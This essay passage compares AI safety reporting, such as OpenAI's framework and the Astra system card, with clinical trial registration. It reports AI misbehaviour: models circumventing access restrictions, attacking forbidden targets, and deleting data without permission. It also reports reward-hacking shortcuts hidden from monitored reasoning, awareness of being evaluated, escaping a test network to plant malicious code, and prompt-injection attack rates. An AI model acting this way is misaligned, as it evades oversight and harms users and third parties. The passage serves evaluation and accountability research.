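| Critical level in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Astra reaches the level | Reported as defined |
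| Response to Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stricter safeguards, and a pause for work that did not meet them | Depends on dates |
| Framework itself | OpenAI expects to update it before any model reaches Critical | Astra reaches Critical | Check for later versions |
| Biology tests for High | Framework promises thresholds set in advance but lists no tests | Four named tests with thresholds | No list in the framework to compare |
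| Biology tests for Critical | Three tests in earlier practice | Two retired and three added, with final results for the retired ones | Declared change, correct |
| Refusals during ability tests | Test a version that hardly ever refuses | Many refusals, which OpenAI counts as correct answers | Different method, disclosed |
| Outside testing | Where OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible | Results from three outside organisations, some unfavourable | Reported |

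The promise to halt development is the hardest to judge. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It then tightened its safeguards and paused any work that did not comply. This was not a full halt, but the framework requires one only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so whether the company kept its promise depends on when it specified them. An auditor would also need the version of the framework in force that August, which may be unavailable because a company's website, unlike a medical registry, need not keep old versions.

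The lack of named tests is the framework's main weakness as a protocol, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, also notes the missing detail. The framework refers readers to past system cards for examples, so an auditor could use those as the dated record. These are the results of three of the four biology tests for the High level:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
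|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

On the last test, whether Astra crosses the threshold depends on how its refusals and partial answers are counted. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and the adjustment counts as correct another 16 that it refused or answered only in part. This is the cautious choice, because crossing a threshold leads to stricter safeguards. Unlike a drug company, which wants its trial to reach the threshold for success, an AI developer may prefer its model to stay below the threshold for danger. An auditor should therefore look hardest for undeclared changes that lower a score.

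Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Even a threshold fixed in advance therefore doesn't determine the outcome. This allows sensible judgement when a test is flawed, but it also means that no single result can count against the company the way a failed primary outcome counts against a drug.

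OpenAI handled the change of tests for the Critical level well. It explained that the new tests give a better signal and reported results from the retired tests one last time. Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four new tests. Those results count as confirmatory only if OpenAI chose the tests and thresholds before seeing Astra's scores.

The card also has a dated change log with six entries from its first month. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. It also updated some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. In an entry from 9 September, OpenAI said it had removed a graph to reduce confusion. Researchers in most of the medical trials in the COMPare audit did not declare their changes this clearly.

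### Tests built from an older model's failures

When a task ran into a restriction, such as a message denying access, Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI developed this test after earlier models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

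Tests built from an older model's failures can make a newer model look safer even when it is not. If two models each fail on a random tenth of all prompts, a test made up of the older model's failures will show a failure rate of 100% for the older model and about 10% for the newer one. The effect is smaller in real models because they share many weaknesses. OpenAI warns of a similar problem with its jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to defeat earlier models.

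A simulation based on ordinary work provides better evidence. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, restored each conversation up to a certain point, and let each model continue with simulated tools. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. This is a 53% reduction, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the flags are treated as independent. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain and the flags came from OpenAI's own program.

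### The Gemini 4 report and the wrong outcome

In reinforcement learning, a language model can sometimes earn reward through a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for shortcuts. In one small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts reached this written reasoning by accident. The run was not part of any released model. Google described it in the Gemini 4 report, which Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented to the public. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

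| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Signs of shortcuts became more common while the model wrote about them less, so a researcher who measured only the wording would have concluded that the penalty worked. In a comparable run without the visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, but it comes from comparing only two runs.

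The three figures can be combined if shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, there would then be 1,260 at the end. The number the model never mentioned would have quadrupled, from 112 to 459, while the number it mentioned at least once would have fallen by only 10%, from 888 to 801. Most of the 61% drop would therefore come from the model writing less about each shortcut.

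The share of shortcuts that were silent would also have been a poor primary outcome, because it can rise even when the model improves. If training had cut the number of shortcuts from 1,000 to 308 without changing the 112 silent ones, that share would have risen to 36.4% as well.

A registration should have named the number of shortcuts per 100 tasks as the primary outcome, counted from the solutions without using the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention should have been a secondary outcome, because it shows how many shortcuts developers would miss if they relied on reading the reasoning. The registration should also have specified a comparison run and several seeds for each condition. Safe RL usually avoids relying on the agent's own account because the simulator counts the unsafe steps.

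### Reporting standards, laws and outside tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for how system cards report tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess a finished card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three system cards from spring 2025 with the standard. All three predate STREAM, so the comparison provides a baseline but can't show whether the standard changes what developers report. STREAM's first version doesn't cover cybersecurity, the area in which Astra reached the Critical level.

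California has turned part of this practice into law. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and how much outsiders were involved. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

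The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Companies that follow the Act's voluntary code of practice send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, so the EU relies more than California does on officials, rather than readers, to check the evidence.

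Outsiders also run their own tests. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks to measure how often instructions hidden in the material an agent reads could make the agent do harm, such as stealing data. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

Gray Swan ran these tests in collaboration with OpenAI, and the figures compare Astra with an older model from the same company. Customers choosing between companies need a comparison that covers models from each. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a comparison in which the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Whoever runs such a comparison chooses the tasks and defines cheating, and could register both choices before each new model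 comes out.

An outsider can also examine a developer's argument instead of repeating its tests. Barrett (2026) reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a model is unable to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. Such a review can find a gap in the reasoning even if every measurement is correct.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A language model can change between the test and the release, and again afterwards, unlike a drug, which has the same chemical formula in the trial and in the pharmacy. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. A useful registration would identify the exact version of the model and require key tests to be repeated on the version customers receive.

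Models may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI checked for the same problem in its coding simulation by excluding tasks where Astra or Sol had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this check misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

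The problem also makes bad results hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra went outside the exercise and took malicious actions, such as trying to plant harmful code in other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

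No outsider has to approve a developer's safety report before publication, as a journal editor must approve a report of a clinical trial. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and California can sue over a false report, but neither approves system cards before they are published. A company can therefore announce a new model with whatever tests it has chosen, and critics can respond only afterwards.

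Readers also can't repeat many of the tests, because the companies keep the data secret. In its framework, OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety. Publishing a detailed biology test could help someone build a weapon. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would make those models' scores unreliable. Publishing tests based on users' conversations raises privacy concerns.

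These reasons justify withholding the questions, but not the rest of the plan. OpenAI published its biology thresholds next to Astra's scores, so publishing the same numbers before testing would have revealed nothing more. A developer could also announce the names of its tests, the number of runs and the rule for handling refusals. If the questions are secret, it could publish a hash of them in advance and let a regulator check the questions against it later.
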